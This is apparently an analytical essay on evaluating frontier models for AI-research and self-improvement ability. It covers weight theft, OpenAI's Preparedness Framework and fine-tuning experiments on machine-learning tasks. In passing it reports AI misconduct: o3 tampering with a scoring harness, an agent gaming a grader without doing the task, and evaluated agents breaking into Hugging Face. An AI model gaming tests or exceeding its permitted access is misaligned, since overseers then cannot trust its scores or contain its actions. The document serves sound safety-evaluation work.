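Even running a leading model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes about 20 of them, or about ten at half a byte per parameter. Training all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model, but some methods train only a small number of added weights and need much less.

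A small criminal group with a million dollars could still afford to fine-tune such a model. At an assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour, it could rent 1,000 processors for 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. That could be enough for substantial training in hacking or fraud, which the group could profit from. It would not be enough to develop better frontier models, which takes many experiments, some very large, and then a full training run. The group would also have little reason to attempt this, and probably no one able to direct it.

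Such a group could still contribute to the AI research threat by selling or leaking the weights to a better-equipped organisation. A developer therefore has to consider who might end up with its weights as well as who might steal them.

A state-backed rival laboratory resembles the developer much more closely. It has its own clusters, researchers and training tasks, as does a rival that buys access to a closed product. But it can also fine-tune the stolen model on its private research problems. It would lack the original training data and the people who know the model best, but its staff know how to run this kind of training and could adapt their existing pipeline.

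The further behind such a laboratory is, the more it gains from a theft. The weights add little if its own best model is already as good, but a laboratory that is behind immediately gets a better research assistant, which it can then train further. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably about six. Stolen weights could save a laboratory that far behind months of work, and more if the model then sped up its research.

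The attacker in the gpt-oss study falls between these cases. It had more than enough skill and money for serious fine-tuning, but Wallace and colleagues assumed that it could not train a comparable model from scratch. That assumption is reasonable for many people who might misuse a model in biology, but for AI research it excludes the rival laboratory, which has the most to gain from stealing the weights. A test that represents such a laboratory should include task-specific fine-tuning on realistic research problems, with a budget closer to a developer's.

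### Testers who can stand in for the attacker

A test with a large budget can still miss what an attacker could do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes human-bounding elicitation, in which the developer appoints a team to play the human adversary. The team uses fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means to get the most dangerous performance it can from the model. The result is an upper bound on the danger only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents.

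In the notation used earlier, if the team's best score is $\hat{C}$, the developer wants

$$\hat{C}\;\ge\;C_a(B,T).$$

A more skilled team with more computing power makes this more likely. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so their failure to get a dangerous result would be reassuring.

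The same contractors could not represent a state-backed AI laboratory. The developer's own researchers probably could, but only if they treated the test as a serious research project and had enough computing power. A few engineers working for two weeks would not match a rival that assigned a large group to the stolen model for six months.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google expects that no other group will put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. It may therefore use its own progress in speeding up research, alongside evaluations, to judge whether a model has reached its AI research thresholds. If the expectation is correct, what Google's researchers achieve with a model gives some indication of what a thief could achieve. But a thief could still put more effort into a particular model than Google does, since Google may move on to a successor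 while the thief keeps training the old one. A smaller developer also has less reason to assume that no rival can put much more effort into research than it does.

For published weights, no team can represent everyone who might train the model. A developer might match any single group $i$, but the open research community includes all of them, so

$$C_{\text{community}}(T)\;\ge\;\max_i C_i(T).$$

The community can do better than its best single group because people share methods, data and fine-tuned weights. One group may publish a useful set of training tasks, another may find a more efficient way to train on them, and a third may combine the two. Some of these methods will not exist yet when the developer runs its test.

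Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements in training methods, or repeating the evaluation as new methods appear. Repeated testing suits a closed product, but for an open model, later tests are useful only for warning governments and informing decisions about the next release. Before publication, the developer therefore needs a safety margin that allows for later improvements in training.

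A published model also becomes less useful for AI research as better ones appear. A laboratory would gain little from spending a year improving an old model if a stronger one were available for free. The margin therefore has to cover the period when people would still choose to build on the model, which may be much shorter than the time the weights stay online. A developer cannot know in advance how long that period will last, and it may be longer if other companies stop publishing their best models.

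### Weight security for AI research ability

Companies that keep their weights private also use evaluation results to decide how well to guard them. Google's framework, in its April 2026 version, recommends security for two levels of AI research ability, numbered to match RAND's scale:

| AI research ability | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
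| The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

For models that accelerate research, Google recommends only security level 3, partly because it expects the gains to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would miss much of the benefit. This argument is good for a criminal group but weaker for a rival laboratory with its own workflows. For full automation, Google recommends level 4 because an actor with enough computing power could quickly develop much more powerful systems. It stresses that this level of security would be effective only if the whole industry adopted it.

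Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also links automated research to security at roughly RAND's level 4. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, this is a recommendation for the industry, not an unconditional commitment by Anthropic. Under this recommendation, a developer should have a convincing argument that theft of its weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves were backed by a leading state. For models that could help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, the argument need only cover individuals and relatively small teams. Anthropic's own security plan for automated research includes "moonshot" projects to find protection against the best-resourced attackers.

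Level 4 is one step below the top of RAND's security scale, so a company that meets it may still be vulnerable to theft by the state-backed laboratory that could make the best use of its weights. Until the company can stop that attacker, it has reason to keep including fine-tuning in its AI research evaluations.

There is also a problem of timing. Suppose a policy requires stronger security once the shipped model's score $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. A thief could steal the model while $S(x)<\tau$ and then train it until its score passes $\tau$. To prevent this, the stronger security has to be in place before

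$$C_a(B,T)\ge\tau,$$

where $a$ is the most capable thief that the current security might fail to stop. Google's acceleration level makes the difference especially clear, because a model reaches it only after people have used it to accelerate AI development. Google does set earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. Those warnings need to leave enough room for what a thief could add by training.

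### An open-weight release from 2026

In releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot addressed one danger of open weights but left AI research ability largely unexamined in public. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service from October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. The licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model. On a test of command-line work, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Metro Libre lists these results and others in finance, design and general knowledge.

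Moonshot's reported safety work concerned hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed related data from the model's training and compared the model with a similar version without that restriction. The released version scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, and the unrestricted version scored 90.5%. This comparison measures the effect of the filtering before release, but not how much of the lost ability a user could restore by fine-tuning.

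Neither news account mentions an AI research evaluation after further training. The US and British government tests of the earlier Kimi K3 also focused on hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Filtering would be harder to apply to AI research because it uses coding and experimental skills that customers want. Moonshot deliberately kept K3.1 Pro's general coding ability, and the model scored close to leading closed models on ordinary coding tasks. OpenAI argued in 2025 that an open model was too far behind to need fine-tuning for AI research, but applying that argument to K3.1 Pro would require new evidence.

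## The developer as the actor: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

If the developer is the actor in the threat model, the reason for leaving fine-tuning out of a customer test no longer applies, because the developer already has the model's weights and the data, training tasks and staff that produced them. A rival laboratory would have to steal the weights or wait for their publication before it could train the model further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because it defines its AI research thresholds by a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers.

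The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI was still applying these thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A month earlier, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

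### Thresholds measured on OpenAI's own researchers

A model reaches High in self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is that the model produces a generational advance, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

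The sign based on speed comes late. OpenAI's example of progress at five times the 2024 pace is four weeks per generation, so a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several" months means three, the company would have made about 15 months of progress by the 2024 standard, or about three generations, before the speed-up had lasted long enough to count. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the threshold too permissive and objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor the number of months. A warning before the speed-up requires measuring the model's ability, because the speed-up is visible only once it has happened.

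OpenAI's response to a High result differs between the three categories, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also sets out.

| Category | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Hacking | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
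| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it sells a model that reaches High in biology, but not before it sells one that reaches High in AI research, so it presumably isn't worried about what customers would do with the latter. It does require security controls, which are aimed at people who might steal the weights and could then train the model. The other actor is OpenAI itself. That fits the harm it describes at Critical, which is research moving so fast that "our current oversight practices are insufficient" to find and reduce new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

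Someone has to use the model to accelerate AI research for the harm to occur, and the candidates are the developer and a laboratory that has obtained the weights, both of which can fine-tune it. This is true even if OpenAI's researchers serve only as a baseline, which OpenAI may have chosen because it knows how fast its own staff worked in 2024 and has no such record for anyone else. The framework also defines High by impact, and a model's impact on OpenAI's researchers depends on the version they use at work, which may have had training that no customer's version has had.

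### An elicitation rule written for adversaries

The Preparedness Framework also calls for evaluations that approximate the most "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model OpenAI is about to deploy. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They should adjust these measures to the access they expect threat actors to have, for instance by fine-tuning the model "if the weights will be released".

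As in the earlier formula, the Preparedness Framework's principle is that the test should match what the actor can do. For self-improvement, that calls for fine-tuning, because OpenAI's researchers have the weights whether or not anyone releases them. But the framework's wording refers to an "adversary" and to people trying to misuse the model, and its one example of fine-tuning concerns outsiders. Read literally, OpenAI has no elicitation rule for its own researchers, whose productivity the thresholds measure.

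Its safeguards have a similar gap. OpenAI plans them around two main sources of risk, malicious users and misaligned models. An employee who trains a better research model with the company's approval, on the company's processors, is neither. OpenAI's thresholds, combined with the principle behind its rule, imply that self-improvement tests need fine-tuning only if we add some assumptions about what a developer can do and wants to do. OpenAI has not drawn this conclusion itself.

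### The argument for measuring trained-up capability

Written out, the argument is:

1. The harm behind the self-improvement thresholds comes about when a developer's research outruns people's ability to oversee it.
2. An evaluation should estimate what the actor in the threat model could get out of the model, given that actor's access.
3. The developer can train the model further with its whole training pipeline, and neither refusals nor access limits prevent this.
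4. The developer has a commercial motive to train the model for research ability.
5. The process that leads to harm can begin before the model's release, or without one.
6. So an evaluation for these thresholds should estimate the model's trained-up capability in the developer's hands, and should do so before the developer relies on the model for research.

The first two premises come from OpenAI's thresholds and elicitation rule, subject to the gap in wording just described. The other premises are claims about how a developer behaves.

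Refusals are a minor obstacle for OpenAI. It trained Astra to refuse disallowed requests in biology, chemistry and hacking, but not to refuse ordinary AI research. If Astra did refuse a research task, OpenAI could train it to comply.

Access is more complicated because individual researchers do face limits. OpenAI restricts access to weights by job and added further controls around Astra in 2026. It encrypted the saved versions of the model, ran alignment tests that could block internal use, and restricted deployment at first before making Astra more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The actor in the argument therefore has to be the company acting through its normal approvals, not an individual employee. The company set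 these limits and can lift them. While in place, they take time and money, which shrinks $T$ and uses up some of $B$ in the formula, but they leave the same kinds of training open. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI has stated its motive publicly. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists "building an automated AI researcher" under the first of the company's three main goals. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already reported early signs of AI accelerating its own development in existing systems. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement.

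OpenAI has also promised restraint, writing that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). The promise covers only full autonomy, so OpenAI remains free to train a model that does research under people's direction, which is roughly what High describes. The premise about motive is therefore well supported for High. The evidence for Critical is mixed, because OpenAI wants an automated researcher but says it will hold back from letting one run the whole process.

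Competition could weaken that restraint. Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes in that version.

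Theft may never happen, but once a developer has made automated research a company goal, further training for research is close to certain.

In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote afterwards that internal development and testing become riskier as models grow more capable. The break-in shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but it is weak support for the premise about timing because it has little bearing on the speed of research. A better reason for the premise is that the company develops its next model internally, so a model can accelerate that work from the day researchers start using it, and the company could keep its best research model in house for good. Acceleration does not harm anyone by itself, but it becomes dangerous if oversight falls behind. That may take months, and by then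 a test scheduled for the week before release would be far too late.

OpenAI's policy partly does this. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially raise the frontier of capability, and it can choose to test a model partway through development if its forecasts indicate severe risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, limits its coverage of internal use to "some cases" involving models that circumvent oversight.

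The premises hold well enough that what matters for a developer is a model's capability after further training, at least around the High threshold. Whether a tester has to do that training to estimate the capability is a separate question.

### A company's effort compared with a bad actor's

Google DeepMind's standard for elicitation, what "a motivated bad actor would carry out", is sensible for misuse. A small group planning an attack has little money and few specialists, has to hide from the police and the developer, and may need the model for a single project. Testers who match such a group's effort get a fair estimate of the danger. If they went far beyond it, they could report an alarming score that no such group would reach.

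A company doing authorised research works under different economics. It recruits specialists openly and pays for the training once, while everyone on its staff gets the benefit. Suppose $n$ researchers each save $h$ hours a week, an hour of their time costs $w$, and the company uses the improved model for $t$ weeks. Further training at a cost of $K$ pays for itself when

$$n\,h\,w\,t > K.$$

In an example with invented but moderate figures, 1,000 researchers each save two hours a week, valued at $200 an hour. The company gains $400,000 a week and recovers the cost of a $5 million training run in twelve and a half weeks. Five criminals each saving two hours a week at the same rate would gain $2,000 a week and need almost 50 years. The calculation leaves out the value of reaching the next model sooner, which is probably the larger part of the gain for a leading company.

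The word "bad" is a problem, as is the amount of effort. When applied inside the company, it leads a tester to think of a malicious employee, who is a weaker actor than the company itself. In the self-improvement case, the harm could come from conscientious researchers who each make a reasonable decision to use a better tool.

The progress measure in Google's 2026 framework suits AI research better because it counts the developer's real effort, but it can do so only after the speed-up has happened.

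### How much ordinary training leaves undone

An obvious objection is that the developer has already done the training. In biology, the developer creates much of the gap between the shipped model and one given further training. It trains the model to refuse, may filter dangerous texts out of the data, and has no business reason to make the model good at handling pathogens. With AI research, it has a strong business reason to make the shipped model as good as it can. Coding and running experiments are among the main targets of ordinary post-training, so another round might add little. The commercial motive therefore makes further training likely, but it also means that the shipped model has already had much of that training.

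This is a good reason to expect a smaller gap than in biology, but it does not establish that the gap is small. A model for general sale is a compromise between many uses, and the developer also has to keep it fast and cheap. The company could train an internal version on its own research problems, such as writing code for processors that no customer has. It also stops training at a release date chosen partly for business reasons, and could resume the following week. Researchers have begun to run experiments on machine-learning tasks to measure how much such training adds.

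OpenAI's current tests could easily miss a moderate gain. On the research debugging test, where Astra solved 32 of 41 bugs, each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points. If the 41 bugs are a random sample of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers run into, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{41}}\approx 0.065,$$

and a rough 95% interval runs from 65% to 91%. Training that enabled the model to solve four of the nine remaining bugs would raise the score to 88%, still inside that interval. A tester who wanted to know whether fine-tuning helps would need more bugs, or repeated runs of both versions on the same ones.

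The closer a model is to the threshold, the more the size of the unknown gain matters. For a weak model, a rough upper estimate is enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra is close to the threshold, because OpenAI does not state what debugging score would indicate High.

### Testing stronger versions as they appear

If a model has not been stolen or published, nobody can create a stronger version without the developer's cooperation, so the developer can wait until that version exists and test it rather than guess what training might do. This is the strongest objection to training a stronger version specially for an evaluation.

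It works only if the company tests the versions it makes. OpenAI requires a test of an update or distilled model if its capability increases by an unexpectedly large amount. A footnote adds that when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that did not reach High, the result will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This is harmless for a version tuned to a particular writing style, but for a version trained on research tasks it assumes, without a test, that capability has not increased significantly. People will often not know about an increase until someone measures it.

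Waiting also uses up time needed to prepare. Suppose that upgrading security takes six months and that training the current model up to High would take six weeks. A company that starts the upgrade when the trained version crosses the threshold will have a High model under the old security for six months. OpenAI recognizes this problem and justifies the High threshold partly as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require. It also says it will start on safeguards when a system looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. To judge this, it needs to estimate how much the next few months of training will add to the model's capabilities.

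In the system card for o3, OpenAI summarised a related view from METR, which had tested the model in 2025. METR's view was that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model, and that testing during development or allowing for known elicitation gaps may be important. A developer has much less need to train a version just for the evaluation if it tests each stronger version before its researchers use it widely, and keeps a margin large enough to cover its preparation time. The need remains if the developer tests only the models it ships.

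### Inflated scores

Another worry is that training on tasks like those in the test will teach the model the test. Worse, reinforcement learning could teach the model to cheat the grader. METR gave o3 the task of making a piece of processor code run faster. OpenAI reported that in 5 of 24 runs the model tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the functions that measured the time. METR counted those runs as zero. If a grader used in training had missed the tampering, training would have rewarded it, and the model's score would have risen without the model getting better at the work.

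Memory can inflate a score too. In one of Astra's hacking tests, the model failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, but succeeded by exploiting a different one it recalled from the public record. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws made public after Astra's training data cut-off.

The same remedy suits AI research. A tester could train the model on bugs from last year's experiments and test it on bugs from this month's, with people reading a sample of the successful runs to catch tampering. A large laboratory will have enough new bugs for this. For more confidence, the tester could train the model on debugging and test it on a different kind of research work. If the model improves there too, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

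Scores may still be somewhat inflated after all this, and how much that matters depends on the threshold. A false alarm at High would make the company tighten security, which it will soon need to do anyway. At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm there would be very expensive, so the company would be right to ask for better evidence than one high score from a specially trained model. OpenAI already accepts some false alarms. In its governance framework, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

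### The risk of building the version to be tested

The remaining objection, which is specific to AI research, is that a safety team trying to measure the danger could end up doing some of the company's most useful capability research. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, it had no use for the model after the study and could lock it away. But the company would want a model trained for AI research. Its researchers would have good reason to keep using it, and what they learned about training it would carry over to the next model even if they deleted the weights.

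The case for fine-tuning in the evaluation depends largely on whether the company would have done this training anyway. If it was about to, the safety team can test the resulting versions and adds little danger. If it had no such plans, the premise that it has a motive to do the training is weaker, and so is the case for the test. The decision is harder if the company would have done the training in a year and the evaluation brings it forward.

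In that case, the tester can train at two or three small fractions of the developer's budget, measure how fast the score rises, and extrapolate instead of building the full version. The estimate will be uncertain, since a trend over small budgets may not continue over large ones. Near Critical, extrapolation may be the only defensible method, because a company that built a fully automated researcher to find out whether it could would have produced the system whose development its own policy requires it to halt.

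Running the test is also risky. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. A version with stronger research skills, and perhaps fewer refusals, should be isolated and monitored at least as strictly as OpenAI now requires for Astra.

### Adler's review and OpenAI's practice

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler compared companies' commitments and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models. These versions are specially trained to find out how far someone could push a dangerous ability. Adler called the commitment "truly laudable", but the public reports did not make clear that OpenAI was keeping it. He argued that without such tests, companies underestimate the risks of their models.

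One commenter under the post, who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. By this account, everyone agreed, but almost three years later fine-tuning was still not the norm. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on release day, because people keep improving scaffolds. Someone replied that companies sometimes do have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test those either.

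Adler's example was the design of new bioweapons, where the case for testing a task-specific version of the model depends on someone outside the company being able to make that version. In AI research, the developer can make one itself at any time, so outsiders' lack of access is no reason to skip the test.

The commitment Adler described is broader than anything in version 2, so it presumably came from OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version from December 2023. The current elicitation rule mentions fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. If Adler read the older commitment correctly, OpenAI narrowed it. None of the twelve items in version 2's list of changes mentions the narrowing, and the item on elicitation describes the new text as "more detail".

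Other companies' policies have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The paper also found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

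OpenAI's practice since April 2025 matches the narrower wording. It fine-tuned gpt-oss, whose weights it was about to publish, though only for biology and hacking. For Astra, whose weights stay private, OpenAI used a helpful-only version in several biology tests for the Critical threshold. Using a helpful-only version is not task-specific fine-tuning, and in some cases it hardly changed the scores. The helpful-only version scored 0.45 at predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary version. It did slightly worse than the ordinary version at predicting how mutations change a human protein, scoring 0.35 against 0.40.

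OpenAI does not mention running the five self-improvement tests on a version trained further for research. It does caution that the NanoGPT result, for example, does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate training runs at the frontier. This caution is about whether a small task can represent a large one, and it applies equally to the shipped model and to any version OpenAI trains from it.

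The biology and hacking parts of the card also include results from outside evaluators, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, but the self-improvement part has none. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the earlier GPT-5.5 card on the same point, saying that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. Outsiders could rerun some of these tests on the shipped model, but without access to the weights and to OpenAI's research tasks, they could not find out how capable the company's own researchers could make it.

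## Experiments in training models on machine-learning research tasks

If further training hardly raised a model's score on research-like tasks, it would matter little whether an evaluation assumed a customer or the developer, because both would get about the same performance out of the model. In the earlier notation, the quantity to measure is the gap

$$G_a(B,T)=C_a(B,T)-S(x),$$

the difference between the best score that actor $a$ could reach and the score of the shipped model. A training experiment on held-out tasks gives a rough lower bound on the gap for its budget, since a better method might have raised the score further. In 2024 the gap looked small for a model with good post-training. Since 2025, researchers have trained models directly on machine-learning tasks and found much larger gains, though only in fairly small models.

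### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

A gain of ten points can mean very different things on different benchmarks, which is why the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues expressed gains as extra training compute. They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ scores $p^*$ once it has some enhancement, such as fine-tuning or a new tool. Let $C'$ be the computing needed to train a model that reaches $p^*$ without the enhancement. Then

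$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

The definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as possible.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Since a model trained with $20C$ and no tools still fell short of Toolformer, $C'>20C$ and the gain is above 20. The fine-tuning used about $0.001C$. The gain applies only to those benchmarks, because a calculator helps only with arithmetic, while 20 times more training would improve a model at almost everything.

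METR measured the gains from post-training in March 2024, using 195 agent tasks. The raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of them in a simple scaffold, and the version OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically after competent post-training.

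That is weak evidence about AI research. Only one of the 195 tasks was a machine-learning experiment, and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which at the time offered training by imitation but not reinforcement learning. METR expected substantial room for improvement.

### How the training loop works

Most of the later experiments use MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent gets the data and has to make predictions for a hidden test set. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human competitors.

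Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with only three billion parameters, on 12 of these competitions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads the description of the competition and writes a plan and a complete program.
2. A sandbox, isolated from other systems, runs the program, which trains a predictive model and saves its predictions.
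3. A grader compares the predictions with the hidden answers and returns a score, which serves as the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely and programs like the low-scoring ones less likely.

The updated model then writes new programs. Yang and colleagues trained on batches of 128 programs until the reward stopped rising, which took one to three days per competition on eight A100 processors. At $2.50 per processor-hour, training for each competition would cost roughly $500 to $1,500.

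In a competition to identify plants from their leaves, the model had an error of 0.88 before training and 0.12 after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, had an error of 0.44 with a good scaffold and no further training. Across the 12 competitions, the trained model did 22% better than Claude on average. In the paper's table, the trained model has the best score of all the models in the main comparison on seven competitions, although the number given in the text is eight.

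This comparison favours the trained model. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each competition and tested it on that same competition. They also based the reward on the hidden test answers, and reported the best of 128 final programs as judged by those answers. The experiment therefore measures how much training can improve a small model on one known problem, and provides no evidence that the model became better at machine learning in general. Such training may still be useful to a developer that wants to make one piece of training code faster, because it can train a model on that exact problem and keep the fastest program.

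### Slow experiments and sparse rewards

Training on short mathematics problems is fast because a computer can check an answer almost instantly. In machine learning, each reward may require training another model first. If the algorithm compares $N$ attempts at a task, each attempt runs code up to $K$ times, and each run takes $c$ seconds, the total running time for one task is up to

$$N\times K\times c.$$

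Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, timed programs for 60 MLE-bench tasks and found that a run took 196 seconds on average, so an attempt with 20 runs takes over an hour. To shorten this, they had language models create 848 small tasks modelled on the originals, with 50 to 200 data samples each. Runs on these tasks took 14 seconds on average, which brings 20 runs to under five minutes.

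Slow programs also bias what the model learns. In a fixed training period of length $\tau$, the number of results from an approach $x$ is roughly

$$n_x\approx\frac{\pi(x)\,\tau}{\Delta t_x},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model tries the approach and $\Delta t_x$ is its running time. If the model is equally likely to try a ten-second program and a hundred-second one, the fast program produces ten times as many results and has ten times the influence on the weights. In one competition, Yang and colleagues saw the model settle on a simple method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher. They corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels the $\Delta t_x$.

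Rewards are also sparse. Most early attempts earn nothing, so the algorithm has little to learn from. A program that fails while loading the data gets the same score as one that does everything right but saves its predictions in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for steps such as loading the data and building a model. To stop the agent from claiming credit for steps it hadn't completed, they had a separate, unchanged copy of the model insert the progress messages used to award that credit. Rewards can still teach the wrong skill. In a competition to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, the agent learned to program the scoring formula and search the test input for a high-scoring phrase, without using any machine learning.

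### Gains on held-out competitions

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on nine machine-learning tasks and tested it on ten held-out competitions. They trained it first to imitate 10,000 runs by an agent that used GPT-4o-mini and then by reinforcement learning, all on eight A100 processors. To save time, the reinforcement learning started from saved points in those runs and rewarded one step at a time. On the held-out competitions, the trained model improved a starter program by 15.9% on average, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model and 14.9% for GPT-5 in the same scaffold. But two of the ten competitions accounted for nearly four-fifths of the trained model's average, and on several others it gained less than 2%.

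Training on a wider range of tasks improved results on held-out competitions. The average improvement was close to zero after the imitation stage, and rose to about 3% with reinforcement learning on three tasks, 6% with six, and 16% with all nine.

Two larger experiments followed. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, built a pool of 5,758 tasks and trained two models to draft, improve, debug and combine programs. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to plan its own experiments over runs of up to 12 hours. The training method split long runs into sections that each ended with an experiment's result, so the weights could change before a run was over. This left the training process idle 39% of the time, compared with 88% under a standard method that waits for whole runs.

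These two projects and the one by Zhou and colleagues all tested their models on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 easier competitions. The table shows the share of competitions in which each model won a medal.

| Experiment | Model trained | Task pool | Before | After | Larger model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 848 small synthetic tasks | 13.6% | 22.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 31.8% |
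| Same | Qwen3-14B | Same | 18.2% | 22.7% | Same |
| Same | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Same | 13.6% | 27.3% | Same |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5,758 tasks, mostly from Kaggle | 34.9% | 53.0% | Grok 4.5: 65.2% |
| Same | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Same | 39.4% | 60.6% | Same |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 288 competitions and tasks from 164 scientific papers | 37.9% | 72.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.3% |

Scaffolds and time limits differ between experiments, so scores are comparable only within an experiment. Each competition is worth about 4.5 percentage points, so Zhou and colleagues' gains amount to one to three competitions. Their 30B model gained nothing in one of the other scaffolds they tried. Du and colleagues' gain of almost eight competitions is much larger than the variation between their three runs. The medal rate also rose in Claude Code, a general-purpose scaffold, from 42.4% to 69.7%.

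The larger gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary post-training leaves only a small gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was already a finished model, promoted by its makers for coding agents, and further training nearly doubled its medal rate. General agent training explains only part of this. When Du and colleagues trained the model to imitate ordinary coding and tool-use runs, the rate rose from 37.9% to 47.0%. Imitating machine-learning and scientific runs took it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning took it to 72.7%.

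In the same experiment, a tester could easily have missed the last part of the gain. Starting from the 62.1% model, two more standard reinforcement learning methods gave 56.1% and 60.6%. A tester who had tried only those would have concluded that reinforcement learning added nothing, so a failed attempt at training is weak evidence that a model cannot be improved further.
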